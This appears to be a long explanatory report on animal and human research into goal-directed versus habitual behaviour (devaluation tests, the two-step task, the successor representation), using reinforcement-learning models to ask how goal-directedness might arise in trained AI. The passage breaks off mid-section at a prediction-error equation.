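# What Research on Human Planning Predicts About Goal-Directedness in Trained AI

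## What separates goal-directed action from habit?

Goal-directed action is behaviour an agent chooses because it expects that behaviour to produce an outcome it currently values. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers because of past repetition or reward, regardless of whether the agent still values the outcome. Psychologists drew this distinction from experiments on rats, and neuroscientists later linked the two kinds of behaviour to partly separate brain circuits. Since the mid-2000s, both groups have modelled the distinction mathematically using reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward which actions to take.

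Engineers train many artificial agents, including large language models, with methods from that same branch. Research on when animals and people plan may therefore help predict which kinds of training produce an agent that pursues goals, and which produce one that repeats whatever earned reward before. The two are hard to tell apart while circumstances stay the same, but when the outcome loses its value, a goal-directed agent stops the action while a habitual one keeps repeating it.

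### The devaluation test

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. Once it presses steadily, an experimenter takes it away from the lever and lets it eat the same pellets until it wants no more. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less than one that still wants the pellets, and usually call it a habit if the rat presses just as much.

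Experimenters withhold the food during the test because a rat that pressed and received an unappealing pellet could learn from that experience to press less, and even a pure habit would weaken that way. Without pellets, the rat can selectively cut back only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this pellet, and that this pellet is no longer attractive. Unrewarded pressing declines in any case (psychologists call this extinction), so the experimenter needs a comparison with pressing for a food that has kept its value.

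The protocol in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* makes that comparison within a single animal. Rats learned two actions, one for grain pellets and one for sucrose pellets. Each rat then had 15 grams of one food for an hour, followed by ten minutes with both actions available and neither rewarded. A rat that was only full or sluggish would perform both actions less, whereas a goal-directed rat should cut back mainly on the action that used to earn the food it had eaten. The experimenters repeated the test with the other food, and afterwards offered both foods freely to check that the meal had made the rats want that food less.

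Another method makes the food repellent. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a version in which the rat eats pellets and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. In the test, a rat that presses out of habit keeps working for a pellet it would refuse to eat.

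These designs rest on two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues set for goal-directed action. The action must depend on what the agent has learned about its consequences and on how much the agent values those consequences now. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a later statement of the theory, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Devaluation tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, experimenters start to deliver food as often when the rat leaves the lever alone as when it presses, and a goal-directed rat then presses less (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports experiments that applied both tests to the same animals, one after the other. An agent also has to combine belief and desire, and *Translational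 studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, which concerns psychiatric disorders, identifies this integration as a further point at which goal-directed action can break down.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever at the same rate after the reward's value changes has not necessarily formed a habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on unrewarded pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found a similar pattern when they made rats thirstier. Their rats learned to press for a flavoured drink while they had free access to water, and some then went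 22.5 hours without water. The thirsty rats pressed more in the unrewarded test only if they had earlier tasted the drink while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the drink again, both groups of thirsty rats worked for it about equally hard, so the rats without the earlier taste had been thirsty enough but had not yet learned what the drink was worth in that state. Before inferring habit from unchanged behaviour, an experimenter therefore has to check that the subject has registered the change in value.

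Rats with moderate practice usually respond to devaluation, and heavily trained rats often do not, but the amount of practice is not the only factor. Bouton's laboratory taught rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, the pressing was still goal-directed, although about 360 rewards can create a habit when the lever works throughout the session. Habits did form when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward is certain. However, when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, habits formed under either arrangement. Even after a habit has formed, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control.

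### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation the agent can be in, an action is something it can do there, and a transition is the change of state that follows. A reward is a number for how good or bad the immediate result is. A policy maps each state to the action the agent takes, or to a probability for each possible action.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, reduce the rat's task to four states. In the first, the rat can press the lever or go to the food tray. Pressing the lever leads to the second state, where a pellet is in the tray. If the rat then goes to the tray, it reaches the third state, where it has the food and the reward is 1. Any other move, such as visiting the tray too early, leads to the fourth state, which has no reward.

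Pressing the lever brings no immediate reward, so the agent needs a way to credit it with food that comes later. It can do this using the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that action onwards, given the policy it follows afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. If γ is 0.9, going to the full tray has a value of 1, and pressing the lever one step earlier has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

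Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers three interpretations of the discount factor, γ. The agent may care more about the near future. There may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the situation ends at each step. Or γ may be a technical device for making learning less noisy, which fits the common practice of training agents with a discount and then scoring them without one.

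### Two ways to choose

Model-free control means choosing actions using stored values or action tendencies, without predicting what the actions will lead to. In the standard version, the agent learns its values from prediction errors. After each action, it compares the stored value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it reached, then moves the stored value part of the way towards that sum.

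Suppose every value starts at 0 and the rat always moves a value halfway toward its new estimate. On the first successful trial, the press brings no reward and leads to a state with no value yet, so the value of pressing stays at 0. Visiting the tray brings a reward of 1, so the value of that visit rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the press leads to a state now worth 0.5. The new estimate for pressing is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its stored value rises halfway there, to 0.225. Over further trials, value keeps spreading back from the food to the press, until visiting the tray is worth about 1 and pressing about 0.9. The stored value of 0.9 does not record whether it came from a pellet or a drink of water.

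Model-based control means choosing actions using a learned model of their consequences. A rat with such a model has learned that pressing a lever puts a pellet in the tray, that going to the tray then gets it the pellet, and what the pellet is worth. When it chooses, it follows these links forward to work out the value of pressing afresh. This is planning, which means predicting and comparing the consequences of possible actions before choosing one.

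If the rat then eats its fill, the pellet's worth falls to 0. The model-based calculation gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 at the next choice, so the rat has no reason to press. The stored value, however, is still 0.9. A rat relying on it would have to press and eat an unwanted pellet to correct it for the change in the food. The test does not allow this, so the rat's pressing fades only as fast as that of a rat that still wants the food. Drummond and Niv give a human parallel in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. A driver with a mental map can replan as soon as they hear that the usual road home is blocked, while stored values change only when the driver takes the road and meets the obstruction.

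Daw and colleagues used this parallel to match habit to model-free control and goal-directed action to model-based control. The lesion studies they review are consistent with this. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each kind of control can evidently work when the other is disabled.

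The match also suggested why an animal would keep both habit and goal-directed action. Consulting stored values takes little computation, but learning or revising them takes many trials. Searching a model makes better use of each experience, but the computation required rises steeply with depth, since two actions at each of ten steps already give 1,024 sequences. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain.

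Researchers have since extended the contrast to people, mainly with a two-step choice task, and many now use the paired terms interchangeably. The lesion results support that usage less than they support the original distinction, because they separate two patterns of behaviour without showing what each circuit computes. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that habits may rest on repetition alone, with no stored value.

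### A model, a plan and a goal

Having a model of the world, planning with that model, and having a goal are different things. Rats that have wandered through a maze containing no food later learn the way to food there faster than rats new to the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it suggests that the rats built a map before they had any use for it. In another experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for either salty or plain water. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had received salty water pressed harder than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. Dolan and Dayan point out that these rats had learned about the salt when it was irrelevant to them.

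An agent can also use its model before the moment of choice. In a reinforcement-learning method called Dyna, the agent uses its model to rehearse experience between choices, updates its stored values from the rehearsal, and looks those values up when it has to act. Such an agent might have an excellent model and still fail a devaluation test because it had to act before rehearsing with the food's new value. Dolan and Dayan discuss a possible counterpart in the rat's hippocampus, where activity during rest and sleep runs through sequences related to recent experience.

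Planning requires an outcome to aim at, but a system can have the ability to plan without having such an outcome. A satellite navigation program, for example, contains a map and a procedure for searching it, but it has no destination until a driver enters an address.

An agent's goal does not control all of its actions. Drummond and Niv describe people who have moved house and can plan a new route home from work, yet turn towards the old address while talking to a friend. They want to get to the new home and know where it is, but neither that desire nor that knowledge controls which way they turn.

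### The training algorithm and the trained policy

In the lever example, learning adjusts the same table of values that the rat uses to choose its actions, so we can infer how it chooses from how it learns. We can't make the same inference for neural networks, and claims about goals in trained AI depend on understanding why.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, while the trained policy is the computation that the finished network performs to turn an input into an action. In typical model-free training, the network tries actions and receives rewards, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that actions that did better than expected become more likely. The algorithm contains no map and predicts no sequence of events, but it puts few limits on what the network computes between input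 and output. If a network earned more reward by representing the layout of a maze and searching it than by storing a list of turns, the same adjustments could favour weights that carry out the search. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

The reverse mismatch is also possible. Engineers can use a model to plan good moves during training, then train a network to produce those moves directly from the position. The finished network may do no planning of its own. Miller and colleagues describe a similar process in animals, in which a goal-directed system repeatedly chooses the same action in the same situation until a habit system takes over.

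Training a language model with model-free reinforcement learning does not by itself make its behaviour habitual or make reward its goal. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the model's weights in favour of high-reward behaviour, but the trained policy may or may not represent reward as an outcome to bring about.

The distinction also affects how to run the rat's test on a machine. Freezing the weights stops the training algorithm, but a network with a memory of recent events may still adjust to rewards it observes during the test. In meta-reinforcement learning, slow changes to the weights produce a network whose activity implements a second, faster form of learning. It therefore makes as much sense to withhold reward when testing such a network as when testing a rat.

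### Explicit goal-directedness

In this report, an animal or machine is explicitly goal-directed when it represents an outcome, predicts which actions lead to it, and acts because of that representation and prediction. Its behavior must therefore change when the outcome's value changes or when the action leads to something else. This definition excludes policies that reliably bring about an outcome without representing it, as a heavily trained rat may do when it collects its pellet. It also excludes agents that represent an outcome but don't use that representation to choose their actions. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and the goal can come from any source and last for any length of time. A self-driving car that plans its route to a passenger's address meets the definition for the length of the trip.

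Behaviour can be goal-directed to different degrees. Rats that respond to devaluation often press less rather than stopping, so part of their behaviour seems insensitive to the outcome's value. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* gives even the textbook definition in comparative terms, with habitual actions depending less on the value of the outcome and being relatively insensitive to whether the action causes it. Miller and colleagues likewise describe a continuum of "model-basedness".

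Behaviour can even switch from habitual to goal-directed within a few seconds. In an experiment that Drummond and Niv recount, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the rats were full, they pressed the lever as before but pulled the chain much less. One explanation is that an animal can predict the result of the last step more accurately than the result of an earlier one. Drummond and Niv compare this to expert chess players, who rarely plan many moves ahead in the middle of a game and instead rely on a trained sense of which positions are favourable. Near the end, when few pieces are left, they work through every relevant sequence of moves.

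## What does the two-step task show about human planning?

A devaluation test changes an outcome's value once and then measures whether behaviour changes. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) wanted to follow people's planning over hundreds of choices, so in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* they introduced the two-step task, a game in which the outcomes keep changing in value. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most influential task of its kind, and much of the evidence on when people plan comes from it.

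### The design

Each trial has two choices. The player first has two seconds to pick one of two options, A or B, which in the original were Tibetan characters with no useful meaning. That choice leads to one of two second-stage states, each with its own colour, say pink and blue. A leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. Researchers call the 70% transitions common and the 30% transitions rare. Each state offers another pair of options, and the one the player picks pays some money or nothing.

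Each of the four second-stage options has its own chance of paying. After every trial, the computer adds a small, independent random number to each chance (normally distributed, mean 0, standard deviation 0.025), and a chance that reaches 0.25 or 0.75 bounces back. A good option can become a poor one within the 201 trials, so the player has to keep learning. The 70/30 transitions never change. Daw and colleagues told players all this in advance, including that A and B each led mainly to one colour, but left them to discover which.

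Because the rewards drift, the task works like a continuous devaluation test. The first choice corresponds to the rat's lever press, and the second-stage state corresponds to the food, whose value keeps changing. Unlike the rat during its test, the player keeps receiving rewards, so researchers need the rare transitions to tell the two kinds of control apart. In those transitions, the player learns about a state after choosing an option that seldom leads there.

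### One trial in numbers

Suppose the player picks A, and A happens to lead to blue. The player takes the better of the two blue options and gets a reward. Should they pick A again on the next trial?

A model-free learner raises its stored value for A because choosing A led to a reward. A model-based learner uses the reward to update its estimate of the blue option, then works out which first choice is more likely to lead back to blue. B leads there 70% of the time and A only 30%, so the model-based learner switches to B.

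To put numbers on this, let the learner start by valuing the better option in each colour at 0.5 and the other at 0.25, with stored values of 0.5 for both A and B. The equations below follow Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. MF(a) is the model-free value of first-stage option a, Q(c) is the value of second-stage option c, and r is the reward, 1 or 0. The model-free learner makes one correction on reaching the second stage and choosing there:

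MF(a) ← MF(a) + α × [Q(c) − MF(a)]

It makes two more when it sees the reward, both using the old value of Q(c):

Q(c) ← Q(c) + α × [r − Q(c)]

MF(a) ← MF(a) + α × λ × [r − Q(c)]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each value moves towards the new evidence. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference between the actual and expected reward is applied directly to the value of the first choice. If λ is 0, the value of the first choice is updated only from the value of the second-stage option that followed it, as with the lever press in the earlier example.

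Let α and λ both be 0.5. The first correction is zero, because the blue option and A both start at 0.5. The reward is then 0.5 better than expected, so the blue option rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. B stays at 0.5, so the model-free learner prefers A.

The model-based learner keeps the same second-stage values but works out the first-stage values afresh from the transition probabilities, assuming that it will take the best option in whichever state it reaches:

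MB(a) = P(pink | a) × max Q(pink) + P(blue | a) × max Q(blue)

For A this gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575. For B it gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the model-based learner prefers B.

Daw and colleagues allowed for a player who does some of each by taking a weighted average of the two values:

net(a) = w × MB(a) + (1 − w) × MF(a)

A weight w of 0 means purely model-free choice, and 1 means purely model-based choice. In this example, the weighted average favours repeating A until w passes about 0.56. The last step converts the values into a probability of repeating A, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D)), where D is A's net value minus the other option's. When β (beta) is 0, both options are equally likely, and when β is large, the player almost always takes the one with the higher net value.

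### Reading planning from repeated choices

Because researchers can't observe a player's stored values directly, they count how often players repeat their first-stage choice, or "stay", after each kind of trial. The table gives the chance of staying that the equations predict from the starting values above, with β = 5 and, in the last column, w = 0.39. These settings are close to the medians that Daw and colleagues estimated from their players.

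| Previous trial | Model-free (w = 0) | Model-based (w = 1) | Mixture (w = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| Rare transition, reward | 65% | 38% | 55% |
| Common transition, no reward | 35% | 38% | 36% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 35% | 62% | 45% |

The model-free learner responds only to reward. It stays 30 points more often after a win than after a loss, whether the transition was common or rare. For the model-based learner, a rare transition reverses the effect of reward, so it stays after losses and switches after wins. In the mixture, reward has an effect of 28 points after common transitions and about 10 after rare ones.

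Researchers usually look for these two patterns by using logistic regression to predict whether the player stays. The predictors are the previous trial's reward, its transition, and the interaction of the two, which measures how much the effect of reward depends on the transition. Researchers take the overall effect of reward as the sign of model-free control and the interaction as the sign of model-based control. Many also fit the full equations to each player's sequence of choices and report w. The regression needs fewer assumptions, but in its usual form it uses only the previous trial, whereas the equations use the player's whole history.

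### The original result

Seventeen adults played the game in a brain scanner. As a group, they showed both patterns, the effect of reward (p < 0.00000001) and the interaction (p < 0.00005). They also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people, the interaction in 10, and both in only 7.

The median fitted w was 0.39, and half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixed model explained the choices better than either kind of learning alone. Because the fit assumes one constant weight for the whole session, a player who blends the two values on every trial could get a similar w to one who alternates between planning and repetition. A w of 0.39 therefore does not mean that people planned on 39% of trials.

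Later experiments have found the mixture many times. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, found both effects, with an average weight of 0.63. The pattern is more stable than the weight, which is hard to compare across studies because researchers keep changing the game. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, for example, common transitions happen 80% of the time, players can lose points as well as win them, and the game lasts 500 trials.

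The scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral (lower) part of the striatum tracks prediction errors, and most researchers had taken it to be the output of a purely model-free learner. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected model-based predictions, more so in people whose choices showed more planning. They suggested that the brain may use its model to train its stored values, much as Dyna does. The scans measure blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of activity, so the model-based and model-free parts of the signal may have come from different sources. Either way, finding both model-based and model-free influences in people's choices does not establish that two independent controllers produced them.

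### A second task that occupies working memory

If planning depends on holding information in mind and working with it, giving people something else to remember should reduce it. *The Curse of Planning* (Otto, Gershman and colleagues, 2013) tested this by adding a second task to some trials. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes the procedure. At the start of each of these trials, players saw two numbers that differed in value and in printed size, and had to remember both. After the reward appeared, they were asked which side had shown the number with the larger value, or the larger size. On these trials players relied strongly on model-free control, and the model-based influence almost vanished. Because the same people did both kinds of trial in the same session, differences in ability or motivation between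 people can't explain the result.

*Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) replicated the effect and found that it was no longer detectable after practice. One group of 22 people played with and without the second task on three consecutive days. On the first day, the load lowered w by an average of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Another group of 23 practised the two-step task alone for two days and added the second task on the third. In this group, the load made no detectable difference to w. In the first group, w on loaded trials rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

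Even the trained players chose more erratically under load and took less account of the latest reward. Economides and colleagues also ran a regression that looked back three trials, and they detected no model-free influence on loaded trials in either group. They drew no strong conclusion from this, since the model-free influence under load did not differ reliably from the influence without load. Still, the result suggests that load reduces planning, and it is less clear that load also increases habit.

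Practice has the opposite effect to what the rat experiments might suggest, since heavy training often makes lever pressing habitual. One likely reason is that a rat's lever keeps delivering the same pellet, whereas the chances of reward in the two-step task drift, so no first-stage choice stays best for long. Daw and colleagues likewise saw no trend towards habit over their session. The transitions stay fixed, and with practice people may need less effort to use them. Economides and colleagues also raise the possibility that trained players calculate at the end of a trial, just after the reward, and store the answer for the next one. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate outcomes when they receive a reward and while they rest between trials, as well as at the moment of choice.

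### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the front of the brain, supports working memory and deliberate control. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tested whether planning depends on this region. They used magnetic pulses that dampen activity in the cortex beneath the coil for at least 20 minutes. On each of three days, 25 people received the pulses over the right side of the region, the left side, or the top of the head as a control, and then played 201 trials.

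Compared with the control site, pulses to the right side weakened model-based control (p = 0.01) but did not significantly change model-free control. Pulses to the left side had no overall effect, although people with a smaller working memory showed relatively less planning after them. A direct comparison of the two sides found no significant difference (p = 0.13), so these results do not show that planning depends on the right side and not the left. Players earned about the same after all three kinds of stimulation.

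The experimenters also chose their drift sequences in advance, rather than generating new ones for each player, because drift can happen to leave one second-stage option near its maximum for a long stretch. A purely model-free learner can then produce the interaction that normally counts as evidence of planning in the standard analysis.

The same laboratory then tried to strengthen planning. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Does Not Affect…* (Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues, 2014), 22 people received a weak electric current over the right side in one session and a sham version in another, and neither they nor the experimenter knew which was which. The current changed neither kind of control. Because the study aimed to enhance the region rather than disrupt it, and the experimenters estimated only a 60% or slightly higher chance of detecting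 a real effect, this does not count as a failed replication. The disruption result fits the load experiments, but much less evidence supports it.

### Stress

The evidence on stress is less clear. Kool and colleagues' 2018 review describes an experiment by Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013) in which stress shifted people towards model-free control, but had a smaller effect on those with a larger working memory. We would expect this if stress takes up some of the capacity that planning needs.

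*Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* found a narrower effect. Half of its 52 participants went through a stressful hand-immersion procedure before playing a related two-stage game. The stressed players earned less and picked the better first-stage option less often, but they relied more on model-free control only after a bad outcome. The game differed from the original, so the two results need not conflict. Together they support the claim that stress can disturb planning, but not that stressed people generally fall back on habit.

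### Age and compulsive symptoms

Other studies compare people instead of changing their circumstances. Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016) made the task suitable for children by turning it into a story about space travel, in which the player picks a spaceship, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. According to Kool and colleagues, children showed virtually no sign of model-based control, which emerged over adolescence and into adulthood. Adults who do better on tests of cognitive control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, also tend to show more model-based control.

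Comparisons like these cannot show why a group plans less. The interaction would be absent whether a child had never learned that a particular spaceship usually flies to the red planet or knew this and failed to use it.

Research on compulsivity has the same ambiguity. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) gave the task and a set of psychiatric questionnaires to large online samples. They grouped symptoms into dimensions that cut across diagnoses, and found that weaker model-based control was specifically associated with one they called compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought. In *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021) investigated the source of this deficit. They recorded the brain waves of 192 people during the task and examined their reactions to unexpected transitions. Someone who understands the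 task well should be surprised when A leads to blue, and should respond more slowly afterwards. The results linked the planning deficit in compulsive people to a poor internal picture of the task. If that is right, some people who look habitual in this task are trying to plan, but with an inaccurate understanding of how it works.

The link is less clear for alcohol dependence, which also seems to involve habit. Kool and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found less model-based control in people with alcohol dependence, but the 2025 alcohol study found no difference between people with mild, moderate and severe forms of the disorder. Everyone in that comparison had the disorder, so they might still differ from people without it. All of these findings are correlations, so they don't show whether weak planning contributes to compulsive behaviour, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

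### When people plan, on the standard reading

On the standard reading, people learn in both ways at once. They plan to the extent that they know how the task works and have the working memory to use that knowledge, and otherwise they tend to repeat choices that were rewarded before. The load experiments are the best evidence for this reading, because they changed how much the same person planned from trial to trial, and a second laboratory replicated the effect. They also show that planning takes less working memory as the task becomes familiar, so a person who has played for two days can plan in conditions where a beginner mostly cannot.

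Spare capacity can't be the whole explanation. The players in the original experiment had no second task, no stress and a clear description of the rules, yet after a reward they still tended to return to options that rarely led where they needed to go. Kool and colleagues simulated this version of the game in 2016 and found that planning wins hardly any extra money, which may be part of the reason. Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that some players may plan but misunderstand how the game works, and so make choices that look model-free.

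## How can an agent respond to new goals without planning?

An agent that plans can pass the devaluation test and the two-step task, where outcomes change in value. So can an agent that stores a forecast of where its behaviour leads, separately from what those places are worth. When a reward changes, this agent combines the stored forecast with the new reward to get a new value, without working through any sequence of events.

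In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) named this kind of forecast the successor representation. It is a table with a row for each state the agent may be in now and a column for each state it may visit later. Each entry is the expected number of visits to the column's state if the agent starts from the row's state, with later visits counting for less. Dayan was interested in generalisation, in particular the idea that two states should have similar values if similar states follow them.

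### From transitions to values

Let T be the table of one-step transitions, so that T(s, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes straight after state s. Multiplying T by itself gives T², the probabilities two steps ahead, and T³ gives them three steps ahead. The successor representation, M, adds these up with the discount factor γ:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

The first term, I, is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. It counts the visit the agent is making now. For an ordinary number x between 0 and 1, the series 1 + x + x² + … adds up to 1/(1 − x), and the matrix version works the same way:

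M = (I − γT)⁻¹

To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there, R, and adds the results:

V = M R

*Reward Bases* (2024) derives this from the definition of value, V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …, where R is the reward in each state, T is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, and γ is the discount factor. Factoring out R gives V = MR, where M is the successor representation. An agent that plans stores T and computes the series when it has to choose. A model-free agent stores only V. An agent with a successor representation stores M and R, and computes V with a single matrix multiplication.

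### A maze with four states

Suppose a rat walks from an entrance into a corridor and from there into a food room, which holds ten pellets. There is also a side room with two pellets. It isn't on the rat's route, but the rat knows what is there because an experimenter has put it in that room before. The trip ends in whichever room the rat reaches. With γ at 0.9, M looks like this:

| Starting from | Entrance | Corridor | Food room | Side room |
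|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Food room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Side room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Going in is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 pellets, so the rat should still go in if the experimenter offers it five pellets to stay out.

Now the experimenter places the rat directly in the food room, where it finds only one pellet. The rat updates the reward for that room from 10 to 1. Back at the entrance, it multiplies the same forecast of 0.81 by the new reward, gets 0.81, and takes the five pellets, even though it has not walked the route since the change. A rat relying on stored values would still value the entrance at 8.1 and would go in.

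Next, the experimenter restores the ten pellets but moves a wall, so that the corridor leads to the side room. The rat learns this by starting in the corridor several times. Its corridor row changes to 0, 1, 0, 0.9, and the corridor's value falls correctly from 9 to 1.8. The entrance row stays the same because the rat has not started from the entrance since the wall moved. Going in still seems to be worth 8.1, but the correct value is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The rat therefore turns down five pellets and gets two. A rat that planned would have worked out that the entrance leads to the corridor and the corridor now leads to the side room, and stayed out.

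### Relearning the forecast

The agent can learn M from experience, without knowing T. Each time it moves from state s to state s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α × [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and 0s everywhere else, and α is the learning rate. The rule has the same form as the one for model-free values, except that it predicts visits instead of reward.

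With α at 0.5, the rat's next walk from the entrance to the corridor moves its forecast halfway to the truth. The entries for the food room and the side room both become 0.405, and the value of going in drops to 4.05 + 0.81 = 4.86, just low enough for the rat to prefer the five pellets. A second walk would lower the value to 3.24, and further walks would bring it towards 1.62. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that researchers have usually assumed that people learn by this rule and have seldom tested it against alternatives.

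M also depends on the agent's own behaviour while it was learning. The probability of moving from s to s′ combines how the world responds to each action, P(s′ | s, a), with how often the agent's policy takes that action, π(a | s):

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the corridor has a door to each room, and the rat has always chosen the food room. The forecast then includes no visits to the side room, although the rat could go there at any time. If the experimenter puts 50 pellets in the side room and lets the rat find them by starting it there, the value of going in stays at 8.1, even though the best available plan is worth 0.81 × 50 = 40.5. The rat would therefore accept 20 pellets to stay out. Researchers call this policy revaluation because the new reward changes which action is best partway along the route.

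The table shows the value each kind of agent gives to going in after learning about the change without starting from the entrance.

| Change | Stored values | Successor representation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food room drops from 10 pellets to 1 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Corridor now leads to the side room | 8.1 | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| 50 pellets appear behind the door the rat never chose | 8.1 | 8.1 | 40.5 |

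### Do people make the same mistakes?

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people adapt better to new rewards than to new transitions. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games, each in three phases. In the learning phase, they watched two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. They didn't choose any actions, but they sorted each picture as a face, a scene or an object, which kept them paying attention.

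In the second phase, every sequence began at its middle picture. In eight of the games, the two final pictures swapped rewards (reward revaluation). In another eight, the final pictures kept their rewards but swapped places, so that each middle picture now led to the other ending (transition revaluation). Both changes reversed which starting picture was better. In the remaining four games, nothing changed. In the last phase, people saw the two starting pictures again and rated which they preferred. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers have traditionally treated both kinds of revaluation as tests of model-based learning, since people have to work out the effect on a starting picture they haven't seen since the change.

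People adapted quite well to new transitions, though less well than to new rewards. Their preferences moved further after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but the gap was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the difference between the two scores. Both kinds of change had large effects compared with the control games, about 1.3 standard deviations for rewards and 1.2 for transitions, each measured against the spread of its own difference scores. People also took longer to answer after a transition change.

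None of the three ways of choosing produces this pattern alone. Planning handles both changes equally well and stored values handle neither, so mixing those two only makes a person better or worse at both. A pure successor representation would handle new rewards but leave people no better after transition changes than in the control games. A mixture of the successor representation and planning fits, because the successor representation helps only with new rewards while planning helps with both changes. The slower answers also hint that people planned more when the transitions had changed.

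But a simpler explanation could be that people plan every time and learn about new rewards faster than about new transitions. The second experiment addressed this with policy revaluation, in which people learn only about a reward but a stored forecast still fails. In the experiment, 88 people steered a figure through the rooms of a castle, making two choices on the way to a reward. They played four games, one for each kind of change and one control. After nine relearning trials that never started in the first room, they made a single test choice from that room.

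Compared with the control condition, the odds that people switched their first choice were about 22 times as high after a reward change, 12 times as high after a policy change and 10 times as high after a transition change. The reward condition differed reliably from each of the other two, which did not differ detectably from each other (p = 0.58). Slow learning about transitions cannot explain why people had trouble with a new reward. Momennejad and colleagues modelled the mixture as a weighted average, but described this average as a rough stand-in for more complicated interactions. For example, people might use a model or remembered episodes to update the forecast between choices.

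### One learning signal for two kinds of value

In the standard account, dopamine neurons broadcast the prediction error that trains model-free values. That account had trouble explaining why measures of dopamine function also track how much people plan, and why Daw and colleagues found model-based information in striatal activity. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, showed how one error signal could train both kinds of value. The signal is the usual one:

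δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

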